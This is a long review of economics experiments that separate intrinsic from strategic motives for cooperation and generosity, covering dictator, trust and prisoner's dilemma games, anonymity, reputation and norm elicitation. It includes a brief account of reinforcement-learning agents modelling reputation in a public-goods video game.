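Someone may return a favour because she appreciates it or because she wants another. Economists call the first motive *intrinsic* reciprocity and the second *instrumental* reciprocity. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) compared the two in a game where favours were easy to recognise. In each round a computer proposed a payoff for each of two players. One payoff could be negative, but their sum never was. If both players accepted, they received the proposed amounts, and if either refused, both got nothing. A player who accepted a loss of 20 points so that her partner could gain 70 was doing him a favour.

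Most of the 132 participants accepted losses up to a certain size, however much their partner stood to gain. Cabral and colleagues classify 74% of participants as strictly selfish on this basis, because an altruist should accept a larger loss when it brings her partner a larger gain. About 19% took the partner's gain into account. The partner's past kindness had a statistically detectable effect in only five of 121 individual analyses, about as many as chance would produce.

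A cutoff by itself is weak evidence of selfishness, because a person who follows a norm of putting up with small losses would have one too. How people behave in a last round announced in advance is a better test. People who changed partners after each game accepted 19% of losses in earlier rounds and 11% in such a last round. Some of them had evidently been accepting losses in the hope of getting something back.

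Other participants kept the same partner for all ten games. They accepted 24% of losses in announced last rounds and 23% in earlier ones. Because partners stayed together between games, a favour in the last round could still benefit the giver in the next game. A researcher who had run only this version might have attributed their favours to pure kindness.

Past kindness may have mattered more than the individual analyses suggest. In one version of the experiment with fixed partners, people whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. In the abstract of their published 2014 paper, Cabral and colleagues still favour selfish, forward-looking reciprocity, but they also report a subtler effect of past kindness. That effect could be strategic too, since a partner who has done favours before is a good person to invest in.

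*You always meet twice* separates kindness from strategy by keeping the second meeting secret from some pairs. Each pair played a trust game twice. In this game, one player sends money, which grows on the way, and the other decides how much to return. Some pairs knew from the start that they would play again, while the others were surprised by the second game. Players in the surprise version couldn't have returned money in the first game in order to gain from the second. Participants expected partners who knew they would meet again to behave strategically, and they rewarded kindness that could not have been strategic. People therefore respond to past kindness, at least when they can be sure it was genuine.

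### Generosity towards strangers

If altruism sustains cooperation in repeated games, people who give money to strangers should also cooperate more with partners. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) tested this with 278 people who played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and then a dictator game, in which they chose how much of $6 to give to someone the researchers would recruit later. They therefore couldn't use the gift to reward or punish anyone they had just played with. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

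Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave her partner between 3 and 8, depending on the version. When the partner gained only 3, selfish players had no way to sustain cooperation, and people who later gave money in a dictator game had cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than those who gave nothing. In the versions where selfish players could sustain cooperation, the difference was about 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. People who gave nothing were, if anything, slightly less likely to always defect in those versions.

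It makes sense that generosity would matter most where money gives people no reason to cooperate, because selfish people also cooperate when it pays. But the evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. Only 72 people played the version in which cooperation couldn't pay, and the difference between the versions was statistically significant only after Dreber and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender.

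Dictator gifts can also reflect norms or social image, and they don't show how willing the dictator was to return a kindness, since the recipient had done nothing for her. Participants' own explanations are consistent with the main result, however. A large majority rated earning the most points in the long run as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the other player, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone. People may not know their own motives, but participants trying to make a good impression would probably have exaggerated their kindness, not their interest in money.

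### Why some people still cooperate at the end

If a person stops cooperating in the last round even though she knows her partner would cooperate, the prospect of meeting again was probably sustaining her cooperation. Cooperation that remains in the last round is harder to interpret, because it could come from altruism, reciprocity, norm conformity, a wish to look decent to the experimenter, or habit. Dal Bó points out that people rarely deal with one another knowing which meeting will be their last. They learn early in life that what they do today affects how others treat them tomorrow, and a few may keep cooperating in a laboratory where this is no longer true.

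If habit explains last-round cooperation, that cooperation should fade as people get used to the game, and there is some evidence that it does. In Dal Bó's single-round games with the die, cooperation fell from 26% in the first game to 5% in the tenth. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, participants played 23 to 77 repeated games, and cooperation declined to low levels wherever selfish players couldn't sustain it. But norm-followers and conditional cooperators might also give up after meeting enough defectors, so the decline doesn't prove that the early cooperation was habitual.

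Habits can also carry over from one game to another. Dreber and colleagues found no sign that their different repeated games affected later dictator gifts, but they cite an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand that found large effects. Cooperation in that experiment was about 15% in one set of repeated games and 85% in the other, a much bigger difference than in Dreber and colleagues' experiment. Generosity to a stranger may thus partly reflect what a person has recently got used to, which makes it harder to separate altruism from habit.

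The robot experiment gives a rough idea of how often people cooperate without any social motive. About 10% of people cooperated with the robot when the game had only a one-in-ten chance of continuing. Cooperating lost them money and helped nobody, so they were most likely confused or acting out of habit. People cooperated at about the same rate in the last round of Dal Bó's four-round games. The two experiments differ too much for this similarity to be conclusive, but it is a reason not to attribute all last-round cooperation to kindness or norms.

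People who meet only once can also cooperate strategically if some of them act later than others. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) tests a theory by Gallice and Monzón in which selfish players, unsure of their place in a sequence, cooperate to encourage later players to do the same. The experiment used groups of five. Most participants were free riders, and about 27% fitted the strategic model, which itself involves a good deal of defection. To rule out strategic motives, researchers therefore need a one-shot game in which nobody who acts later can respond to what a player does.

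Researchers have recently also asked people for their plans for a whole game. In the experiment that *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) analyses, participants played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and chose one of ten complete strategies for each. The options included always defecting, copying the partner's last move and retaliating only after two defections. This shows how a person would respond to a defection even if her partner never defects. But someone who chooses to copy her partner may want to deter him from defecting or may just like to treat people as they treat her. None of the ten strategies lets her behave differently in the last round, since the players don't know which round it will be. Adding that option would combine this method with Reuben and Suetens's and show which of the people who threaten to retaliate would still return cooperation when they had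 nothing left to gain.

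## Experiments that vary who can see the choice

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the partner who learns what a player did is also the one who can retaliate. To study reputation separately, researchers show people's choices to others whom those choices didn't affect. Engelmann and Fischbacher did this with their helping game, in which a donor can pay to help a recipient. Eighty students in Zurich played it in groups of 16. Half of each group had public records for the first 40 rounds and the other half for the last 40. Everyone knew about the switch from the start, so that players wouldn't behave differently because they felt stuck in an inferior role.

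The table shows how often donors helped, once the recipient had made enough decisions to have a full record.

| | Recipient's record is public | Recipient's record is private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's record is public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's record is private** | 37% | 32% |

Having a public record raised a donor's helping rate by 37 percentage points, whether or not he could see the recipient's record. The effect of the recipient's record appears much smaller in the table because the averages combine good and bad records. Donors with private records helped more when the recipient's record was better, and never helped a recipient who had helped only once in five turns. These donors couldn't improve their own reputations, so they were responding to how the recipient had treated other people, which economists call *indirect reciprocity*. Donors with public records responded less strongly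 to the recipient's record because they had a reason to help almost anyone.

Donors favoured people with good records, who had generally already earned more, so dislike of inequality doesn't explain this preference. A norm of helping those who help others would explain it, as would a personal wish to be kind to kind people.

The 37 points could include some concern for social image, because other players saw the public records. But donors seem to have been thinking mainly of later gain, because they tended towards the most profitable record, four acts of help in five turns, and someone who wanted to be admired would have had no reason to stop there. A record of four earned a player 2.42 points per round on average, compared with 1.92 for a record of five and nothing for a record of zero. These earnings imply that players with a record of four received help about 64% of the time and those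 with five about 66%, so the fifth act of help brought almost no return. Four was the most common public record, while the most common private record was zero. Donors with public records below four became more likely to help, and those above four became less likely.

Engelmann and Fischbacher call a player strongly strategic if she helped at least twice as often when her record was public as when it was private. This describes 43 of the 80 participants, including 20 who never helped when their records were private. Helping declined only in the last two rounds, and almost all of the decline came from strongly strategic players with public records.

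Strategic helpers also earned more. Strongly strategic players who paid little attention to the recipient's record earned 1.23 times the average for their session, while players who rewarded good records but helped about as much in private as in public earned 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that their results cast doubt on some biologists' argument that indirect reciprocity could evolve because players who help only those with good records outperform others. They argue that people who build a good record without rewarding anyone else's would do even better and eventually undermine cooperation. However, eight of the 20 strategists who never helped in private favoured recipients with good records when their own records were public, which helped to keep a good reputation valuable.

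Donors still helped 32% of the time when neither player's record was visible. They may have cared about the recipient, wanted to increase the total points or followed a norm of helping. They may also have wanted to impress the experimenter, who could see every choice. Engelmann and Fischbacher acknowledge this possibility and add that switching between public and private records may have made participants more conscious of being watched.

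### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) tried to remove this last observer, the experimenter, from the dictator game. They suspected that participants were wondering what the experimenter wanted. Their double-blind game used the sealed envelopes described earlier. Each dictator opened her envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room, and a participant, not the experimenter, handed out the envelopes and recorded what came back.

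About two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and 84% gave a dollar or less. Two gave half, and one gave nine dollars. The average gift was 92 cents, compared with $2.67 from randomly chosen "sellers" whose choices the experimenter could see. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games comes mainly from expectations about how others will react rather than from a private taste for equality.

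But the double-blind game differed from the seller game in more than secrecy. A seller set a price that a buyer had to pay, whereas a double-blind dictator put money in an envelope. Sellers who had earned their role in a quiz also gave little, although the experimenter could see their choices. The difference between their gifts and those of double-blind dictators could have been due to chance.

Bolton and colleagues therefore varied the secrecy while keeping the description of the game almost the same. In the observed version, dictators chose one of six divisions of $10, and the experimenter paid each of them accordingly. In the anonymous version, dictators put the recipient's money in identical unmarked boxes, dropped the boxes into a common bin and left without telling anyone what they had given. The experimenters found no sign that anonymity reduced giving. They suggest that some or all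 of the effect Hoffman and colleagues found might come from how the task was described. Selling something to a person who has no choice but to buy it may create a sense of obligation that filling an envelope does not.

This is a fair criticism of the original comparison, but the new test was not very sensitive. The observed version had only 27 dictators, and 56% of them gave nothing, so anonymity could not reduce giving much further. People gave in the anonymous version too, so being seen by the experimenter isn't necessary to explain why some people give. The experimenter's presence may still matter, though. In Bolton and Zwick's ultimatum game, for example, selfish play was somewhat more common when the experimenter couldn't see who had chosen what.

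### Paying to leave unseen

The recipient is also an observer, who may not know who the dictator is but learns that somebody had ten dollars and gave him one. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) tested whether dictators would pay to keep the recipient from finding out.

Forty dictators first decided how to divide $10 in whole dollars. Then, before the recipients had heard anything about the game, the experimenter unexpectedly offered each dictator the option to take $9 and leave. If a dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game. Eleven of the 40 accepted, including nine who had just decided to give something.

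Someone who cares only about her own money should stay and keep all $10. Someone who also cares about the recipient's money should prefer staying and giving him $1 to leaving with $9, which gives him nothing. So neither selfishness nor altruism can explain why anyone would leave. Dislike of inequality can't explain it either, because leaving makes the outcome more unequal than giving him $1 does.

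Some dictators might have left because they didn't want the responsibility of choosing, because they liked having fewer options, or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to accept the offer. A second study tested these explanations with a private version of the game, in which the recipient never learned where the money came from. Any gift arrived with a note describing it as an additional payment for his time. If these explanations were right, dictators should have left this game too. Only one of 24 did, compared with nine of 21 in a repeat of the original game, so what the recipient would know evidently mattered to them.

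Dana and colleagues suggest that a dictator wants to give what she thinks the recipient expects. If she gives *m* dollars and believes he expects 5, her utility is

*U* = 10 − *m* − *a*|5 − *m*|,

where *a* measures how much she minds falling short of his expectation. Suppose *a* is 0.5. Giving nothing is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.50 to her, and giving half is worth 5, so in the ordinary game she gives nothing. But if he never learns of the game he expects nothing, and leaving is worth the full 9. A dictator with an *a* of 2 gives half if she has to play, and she would also rather leave.

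The formula explains why people left better than it explains why others stayed. It predicts that anyone who gives because the recipient expects more than a dollar will take the $9 instead. Yet 26 of the 43 dictators who planned to give something in the two studies of the ordinary game turned down the $9 and gave. Some presumably cared about the recipient or held sharing as their own standard. Others may have stayed because the experimenter would have seen them leave.

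The experiments also don't show exactly why the recipient's knowledge mattered. A dictator may not want a stranger to think she is greedy, which is a concern for social image. Or she may feel obliged to meet his expectations and be relieved when he has none. Either way, she was not following a norm of sharing that applies even if nobody finds out.

Koch and Normann also varied the recipient's knowledge, but in a double-blind game with recipients chosen at random from British telephone directories. Each dictator divided £10, and the recipient's share went by post. Some recipients also received the instructions for the experiment, while the others received only whatever money the dictator had given them. Dictators gave 10.3% of the money to recipients who would understand what had happened and 9.4% to those who wouldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

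This seems to conflict with the results of Dana and colleagues, whose dictators planned to give $2.67 in the ordinary game and $1.79 in the private one, but that difference could have been due to chance. The clear difference was in how many people paid to leave, an option Koch and Normann's dictators didn't have. Dana and colleagues' dictators were also in the same room as their recipients, and the experimenter knew what they chose. In Koch and Normann's game, the experimenter couldn't identify the dictators, so people who would give only to look good may already have stopped giving. If so, what the recipient knew would have made little difference to those who still gave.

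### Hiding a selfish choice behind chance

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, use social image to explain why typically 20 to 30% of dictators give exactly half, while few give slightly less. A preference for fairness doesn't easily account for this pattern. If the discomfort of being unfair grows smoothly from zero as a dictator moves away from an equal split, keeping an extra dime causes almost no discomfort, and the dictator still gains the dime. So in the norm model described earlier, even a dictator who cares a great deal about equal division gives $4.90 instead of $5.

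Andreoni and Bernheim add an audience. A dictator who gives a share *x* of the prize has the utility

*U* = *F*(1 − *x*, *m*) + *tG*(*x* − ½).

The function *F* increases with the share she keeps and with *m*, her social image. *G* is highest at an equal split, and *t* measures how much she cares about fairness. The audience can't observe *t*, so it guesses *t* from her gift, and a higher guess improves her image.

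People who care more about fairness find it easier to give more, so a larger gift makes a dictator look fairer, but only up to half. Giving 60% is as unequal as giving 40%, so a fair-minded person dislikes it too. Giving half is therefore the best way for the most fair-minded dictators to show how fair they are, and others who are nearly as fair-minded also give half.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that being seen as someone who splits $10 equally is worth $3 to a dictator. If she gives $4.90, the audience infers that she is slightly less fair than people who give half, and her image is worth only $2 to her. She would save ten cents but lose a dollar in image value. The model therefore predicts many gifts of exactly half and none just below it. It also predicts that more people will give half when they care more about their image, as they presumably do when they are easier to identify.

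Andreoni and Bernheim tested a less obvious prediction of the model by giving selfish dictators an excuse. Each of 59 pairs of students had $20 to divide. With some probability, chance rather than the dictator determined the division. At the end of the session, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and what their partners received, but not whether the dictator or chance was responsible. In one version, chance gave the partner either $0 or $20, and in the other, either $1 or $19. The two outcomes were equally likely, so that dictators wouldn't feel they had to make up for a device biased against their partners.

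Each dictator made choices with the probability of a chance division set at zero, 25%, 50% and 75%. She chose only after learning that her choice would count, so the probability shouldn't have mattered if she cared only about her money and her partner's. The table shows the results for the version with a possible forced gift of $1.

| | No chance division | 75% probability of a chance division |
|---|---|---|
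| **Dictator gives $10** | 69% | 34% |
| **Dictator gives $1** | 3% | 48% |
| **Dictator gives nothing** | 17% | 10% |

In the version where chance never imposed a gift of $1, no dictator chose to give $1, however likely chance was to decide the gift. Hardly anyone thinks $1 out of $20 is the right amount to give, but when chance sometimes imposed that gift, a dictator could choose it, keep nearly everything and have the choice mistaken for chance. Fewer dictators gave nothing in that version, even though giving $1 instead cost them a dollar, presumably because a gift of nothing was clearly their own choice.

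This rules out the idea that these dictators gave half purely for their partners' sake or out of a norm they would follow unseen. The 34% who continued to give half may also have cared about the audience. Chance never imposed an equal split, so giving $10 still made a good impression when chance was likely to decide.

Another possible explanation is that a $1 gift seems more acceptable when the device often imposes it. Asking participants what they considered appropriate at each probability would help test this. The experiment also can't separate social image from strategic reputation building, because the participants were economics students at the same university and some might have expected to deal with one another again. Andreoni and Bernheim say they didn't need to distinguish the two for their purposes.

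The model also explains why people pay to leave a dictator game, since leaving lets them keep most of the money without anyone drawing conclusions about their character. The two experiments support each other, because people gave up money in one to keep the recipient from learning about the game, and in the other they exploited the recipient's uncertainty about who was responsible.

### How much difference observers make

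These experiments put participants in unusual situations designed to expose a particular motive. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants, to find out how much observation matters more generally. All the studies compared people whose helpful behaviour was more observable with a control group. They covered donations, blood donation, volunteering and voting as well as laboratory games.

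The average correlation between being observed and behaving helpfully was *r* = 0.141 (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175). If a study observed half of its participants, and half of all participants gave, this correlation would mean that about 57% of the observed people gave, compared with 43% of the others.

The effect varied widely across studies. Bradley and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, observation makes no difference or reduces helpfulness in about a fifth of settings. The table lists features associated with the size of the effect.

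| Larger effect | *r* | Smaller effect | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observers, who only watch | 0.352 | No real observer | 0.100 |
| Choice can affect how others respond | 0.248 | Choice has no such consequences | 0.119 |
| Repeated decisions | 0.269 | Single decision | 0.106 |
| Social dilemma | 0.251 | Bargaining game, including the dictator game | 0.119 |
| Laboratory | 0.170 | Field or online | 0.077 |

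If people cooperate to build a reputation strategically, observation should have larger effects in repeated games and when others can respond to the choice, as it did. But observation also had a small effect when the choice had no such consequences, as it would if people cared about their social image. The result for passive observers is harder to explain by strategic motives, because they took no part in the game and couldn't reward the players. In one of the studies, they stood directly behind the participants and watched them decide. Perhaps close scrutiny is uncomfortable in itself, or participants worried about meeting the observers afterwards. Only 12 effects came from studies with passive observers, so the estimate is imprecise.

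These features also tend to occur together. When Bradley and colleagues analysed them jointly, only the difference between repeated and single decisions remained statistically significant. The other differences may arise partly because some kinds of study repeat the game more often than others.

In the meta-analysis, the average correlation was 0.200 (interval 0.090 to 0.309) across the 12 effects where only an experimenter was watching. This suggests that an experimenter's presence usually matters somewhat, even though Bolton and colleagues found no effect. The effect of observability was no smaller in double-blind studies than in single-blind ones, but the studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the disagreement about experimenters.

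Some researchers have tried to make people feel watched with just a picture of eyes. A picture can't report on anyone or form an opinion, so if it makes people more generous, they are probably reacting automatically. Early experiments seemed to show that pictures of eyes did increase generosity. A meta-analysis by Nettle and co-authors then found that they made people more likely to give something but didn't increase the amount. Northover and co-authors later found no overall effect on generosity in two meta-analyses.

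Bradley and colleagues' estimate of 0.100 for studies with no real observer covers more than pictures of eyes. It includes other methods, such as having people complete sentences that put them in a public or private frame of mind, and some studies that Northover and co-authors excluded. Pictures of eyes may have a small effect in some settings, but the evidence is too weak for experimenters to rely on them to trigger reputational concern. Finding no effect of such a picture is also weak evidence about how people behave in front of a real audience.

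### Cleaning a river with and without identities

Most laboratory games reduce cooperation to a single number. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied 120 people playing Clean Up, a video game in which cooperation takes time and skill. Groups of five shared an orchard and a river. Players earned points, the equivalent of money, by collecting apples, but pollution kept building up in the river, and the dirtier it became, the more slowly apples grew. Any player could leave the orchard to clean the river, while those who stayed behind could collect the apples that grew because of that work.

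In the identifiable version, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous version, all the other players had the same colour, and a player could see only her own recent contribution. Groups cleaned more and collected more apples when players were identifiable. They also took turns at the river more regularly, and the groups that took turns most regularly tended to collect the most apples.

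Hughes and colleagues then trained artificial players to see whether a concern for reputation could produce the same pattern. These programs learned by trial and error from two kinds of reward. They gained points for collecting apples and lost some if their contribution *c* differed from the group's average *c̄*. The second part of the reward was

*r* = −*α* max(*c̄* − *c*, 0) − *β* max(*c* − *c̄*, 0),

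with *α* between 2.4 and 3.0 and *β* between 0.16 and 0.20. Contributing less than the average therefore cost about 15 times as much as contributing more by the same amount. The artificial players also cleaned more and took turns more regularly in the identifiable version.

The model shows that a motive of this kind is enough to produce the pattern, but not that the human players had that motive. Hughes and colleagues interpret the penalty as a concern for reputation, but it could equally well represent conformity to what others do, since it depends on the group's average and not on anyone's opinion. In the anonymous version, the artificial players received corrupted information about contributions, so they could no longer tell what the average was. This would also have hindered a player who wanted only to do her share.

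For reasons unrelated to reputation, anonymity also made it harder for the human players to cooperate. They couldn't easily tell who had just cleaned the river and whose turn was next, or stop cleaning in response to a particular free rider. So the experiment is good evidence that groups cooperate better when they can identify one another and track contributions, but weak evidence that they do so to earn a good reputation. Another version could show everyone's contributions without identifying the players. In Fehr and Gächter's simpler public goods game, displaying contributions without names didn't increase them, but their players didn't have to coordinate who would work when.

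### What anonymity changes and what it leaves

Hiding a choice can weaken a norm as well as remove an audience. A dictator who takes an envelope behind a screen and is told at length that nobody will know what she did may conclude that the experimenter expects her to keep the money and that others in her position keep it. If she then gives nothing, a researcher who attributes the whole change to social image will overestimate that motive. The same problem arises if, as Bolton and colleagues suggest, an envelope evokes less obligation than a sale.

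Doubts about the procedure have the opposite effect. A participant who suspects that the experimenter has secretly marked the envelopes may still give to protect her reputation, and a researcher may mistake her gift for altruism. To prevent such doubts, Koch and Normann had participants draw lots for the job of monitor, so that nobody would suspect the experimenters of planting an assistant. They also used padded envelopes, and the metal discs that replaced missing coins had the same size and weight as the coins. But even a person who believes that her choice is secret may not be able to stop caring how it looks. Dana and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that most people wouldn't pick their noses in view of strangers on a passing train, though they will never see those strangers again.

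People also see their own choices, even when an experiment hides them from others. Koch and Normann conclude that the dictators who gave in their experiment had internal motives, but these include wanting to think well of oneself and to avoid guilt, as well as concern for the recipient.

People can, however, hide the consequences from themselves. Grossman and a co-author studied this in two experiments where participants could learn how their choices would affect someone else's earnings. Many participants were willing to find out after deciding but not before, and some paid to remain ignorant. A person who cared only about the other's welfare would have wanted the information in time to use it. Staying ignorant makes more sense for someone who wants to take the money without seeing herself as selfish.

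## Experiments that measure or change beliefs about others

A player who gives money in a dictator game when nobody can see her may be following a norm. To show this, researchers have to identify the norm independently of her gift. They can ask other people what counts as appropriate before anyone plays, or change what players believe about one another and see whether their behaviour changes.

### Paying people to agree on a norm

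Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured norms by paying people to predict one another's answers. If researchers simply ask people what they think of a selfish dictator, some will give the answer that makes them look good, and even honest answers are personal opinions rather than the shared view that makes something a norm. The study's 199 raters read a description of a dictator game and rated each possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then drew one choice at random and paid $5 or $10 to anyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. A rater who personally sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money still does best to call it very inappropriate if she thinks most of the others will.

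Each rater read about one of two games. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" game, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions, but to end with $8, a dictator gives $2 in the standard game and takes $3 in the bully game. The table shows the average ratings, scored from −1 to 1, for divisions that leave the dictator with at least half.

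| Dictator and recipient end with | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| **$10 and $0** | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| **$9 and $1** | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| **$8 and $2** | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| **$7 and $3** | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| **$6 and $4** | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| **$5 and $5** | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters considered taking worse than failing to give, especially when the dictator left the recipient something but less than half. Krupka and Weber predicted that more dictators would split the money equally in the bully game, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything.

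To test these predictions, they had 106 other students play dictator in one of the two games for real money, under a double-blind procedure. Krupka and Weber assumed that a dictator's utility is

*u* = *βπ* + *γN*,

where *π* is the money she ends up with and *N* is the rating of her choice. They estimated from the choices that *β* is 0.656 and *γ* is 1.858. One point on the rating scale is therefore worth 1.858/0.656, or $2.83, and the whole distance from −1 to 1 is worth $5.66.

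In the standard game, a dictator who keeps everything instead of splitting equally gains $5, but her rating falls by 1.67 points, which is as bad as losing $4.73. With these average weights, she is 27 cents better off keeping everything. In the bully game, taking everything also gains her $5, but her rating falls by 1.83 points, which is as bad as losing $5.18, so she is 18 cents better off leaving the money evenly divided.

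Real people vary, so the model assigns each option a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *u*. The table compares the probabilities that these weights imply with what dictators did.

| Recipient ends with | Standard, model | Standard, actual | Bully, model | Bully, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| **$1 to $4** | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| **$5** | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
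| **More than $5** | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The model gets the direction of the changes right but accounts for less than half of the rise in equal splits. Krupka and Weber also fitted the two weights to these same choices, so the match in direction is stronger evidence that the ratings help explain the choices than the closeness of the fit is.

Social preferences that depend only on final payoffs can't explain the difference, because the possible payoffs are the same in both games. Inertia might explain part of it, since a dictator who does nothing keeps everything in the standard game but leaves an equal split in the bully game. But inertia should also have made dictators less likely to keep everything in the bully game, and they did so about equally often in both games.

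The ratings are less useful for separating norm conformity from social image. Krupka and Weber's raters also judged a game in which the dictator could take $10 and leave without the recipient learning of it. They rated leaving at −0.07 and staying to keep $10 at −0.82, although the payoffs are the same. This helps to explain why people leave dictator games when they can, but it also means that raters' judgments of what is appropriate depend partly on what the recipient will know.

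Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the rating task online with 751 Americans and again found that people considered taking worse than not giving. Almost half of those who used Krupka and Weber's method at first misunderstood how to answer, yet their ratings were close to the original ratings. Paying people to match other people's ratings made no detectable difference.

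Other participants rated how socially appropriate they personally considered each choice. The gap between the two games was about twice as large in these ratings, which also fitted the original dictators' choices slightly better than the other ratings did. Dictators may therefore have been following their own standards as much as their beliefs about other people's. The comparison can't show whether they were, because the instructions defined "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is right.

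Raters' own interests seem to have little effect on their ratings. In a follow-up to Krupka and Weber's paper, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found similar norms whether the raters were dictators, recipients or outsiders.

The $5.66 is an average, and people differ in how much they will pay to follow a norm. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured this difference with a traffic-light task, in which waiting costs money and benefits nobody. When they grouped people by how long they had waited, the rule-followers sustained their contributions to a public good and the rule-breakers didn't. Later traffic-light experiments by Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo also measured what people believe about others.

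### What others do and what they approve of

Krupka and Weber measured beliefs about what is appropriate, but a person may also want to know whether others behave appropriately. Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm includes both kinds of belief. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to. She calls these beliefs *empirical* and *normative expectations*, which correspond to descriptive and normative beliefs. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, restrict the term "social norm" to regularities that arise in social dilemmas from such conditional preferences.

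A norm of this kind can turn a social dilemma into a coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player earns 5 by defecting on a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. Suppose breaking the norm bothers her as much as losing 3, but only if she believes that her partner will cooperate and that he thinks she should too. If she believes both, defecting is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her and cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates. If she expects him to defect, breaking the norm doesn't bother her, even if she still thinks everyone ought to cooperate, so she defects to earn 1 instead of 0.

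Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested whether expectations about what others do or about what others think one should do matter more when the two conflict. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) describe the design in *Dictator Game Giving*. Some dictators read either that most others had been fair, giving at least 40% of the money, or that most had been selfish, giving 20% or less. Others read what most dictators thought one should give. Another group read conflicting messages, such as that most people approved of fairness but most had been selfish.

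More dictators shared fairly after a message that fairness was common or approved of than after a message that selfishness was. But dictators told that fairness was common and selfishness approved of shared fairly about as often as those told the reverse, as they would if both kinds of information mattered equally. The evidence favouring descriptive beliefs comes from what dictators said they believed. Bicchieri and Xiao found that dictators' expectations about other dictators' choices predicted their own, while beliefs about what others approved of added nothing significant after controlling for those expectations.

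That analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of messages, because the experimenters assigned the messages but not the beliefs. A dictator who has decided to keep the money may persuade herself that most people do, so her stated belief may be an excuse for her choice rather than a reason for it. Bicchieri and Chavez, in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, found this kind of bias in a bargaining game, where people who made uneven offers believed they were fair.

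Raihani and McAuliffe point out that the experiment had no neutral message for comparison, and that dictators couldn't keep everything. They ran their own test with 1,200 online dictators who each had $1 to divide. Some read that most people gave at least a certain amount, either 20 or 50 cents. Others read that "it is suggested" to give one of these amounts. A control group read an irrelevant fact about the ages of online workers.

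Their result was the opposite of Bicchieri and Xiao's. Suggestions made people more likely to give at least the target amount, while information about what most people gave had no clear effect. Across both kinds of message, 56% of dictators gave at least 50 cents when the message mentioned 50, compared with 40% when it mentioned 20.

However, dictators may have taken the suggestion as the experimenters' wish rather than as a sign of what other people approve of. They also knew that the recipient would see the same message, so anyone who gave less than the suggested amount would knowingly disappoint the recipient. The effect could therefore come from concern for social image as well as from a norm.

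*Thinking of norms—or being told what they are* notes that direct comparisons of the two kinds of information have given conflicting results. Differences in wording and in what participants already believed could easily cause this. For example, telling people that most others give 20 cents won't change the behaviour of those who already thought so.

Moral appeals can also increase cooperation without giving players any information about others. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014) showed some players in a public goods game a moral standard based on the golden rule or on utilitarian philosophy. Contributions rose, but the increase didn't last. One explanation, based on Bicchieri's definition, is that players stop following a standard when they see others ignoring it.

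### Conditional cooperation with beliefs held fixed

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr used the strategy method to study how people respond to others' contributions without changing or measuring beliefs. Each member of a group of four first chooses a single contribution to a public good, then fills in a table with her contribution for each possible average by the other three. One randomly selected member contributes the amount her table gives for the others' actual average, and the other three contribute what they first chose. Since either decision may count, everyone has a reason to take both seriously.

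The table uses the others' average contribution because three players can contribute in 21³ = 9,261 combinations, as Cheung (2012) explains in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*. In the original experiment, about half the participants were classified as conditional cooperators and about a third as free riders, who contribute nothing whatever the others do. Later studies typically find 50 to 55% conditional cooperators and 20 to 30% free riders. Most conditional cooperators contribute somewhat less than the others' average, which Cheung calls a selfish bias.

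If researchers know how much a participant would contribute at each average contribution by others, they can predict what she will actually contribute by asking what average she expects. Someone who would contribute 8 tokens when others average 10, and who expects an average of 10, should contribute 8. *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to compare four countries. Participants in the United States and Britain contributed more than those in Morocco and Turkey. Participants in all four countries responded similarly to a given average, but the Americans and Britons expected others to contribute more. Two groups can therefore cooperate at different rates even if their members would respond similarly to the same information.

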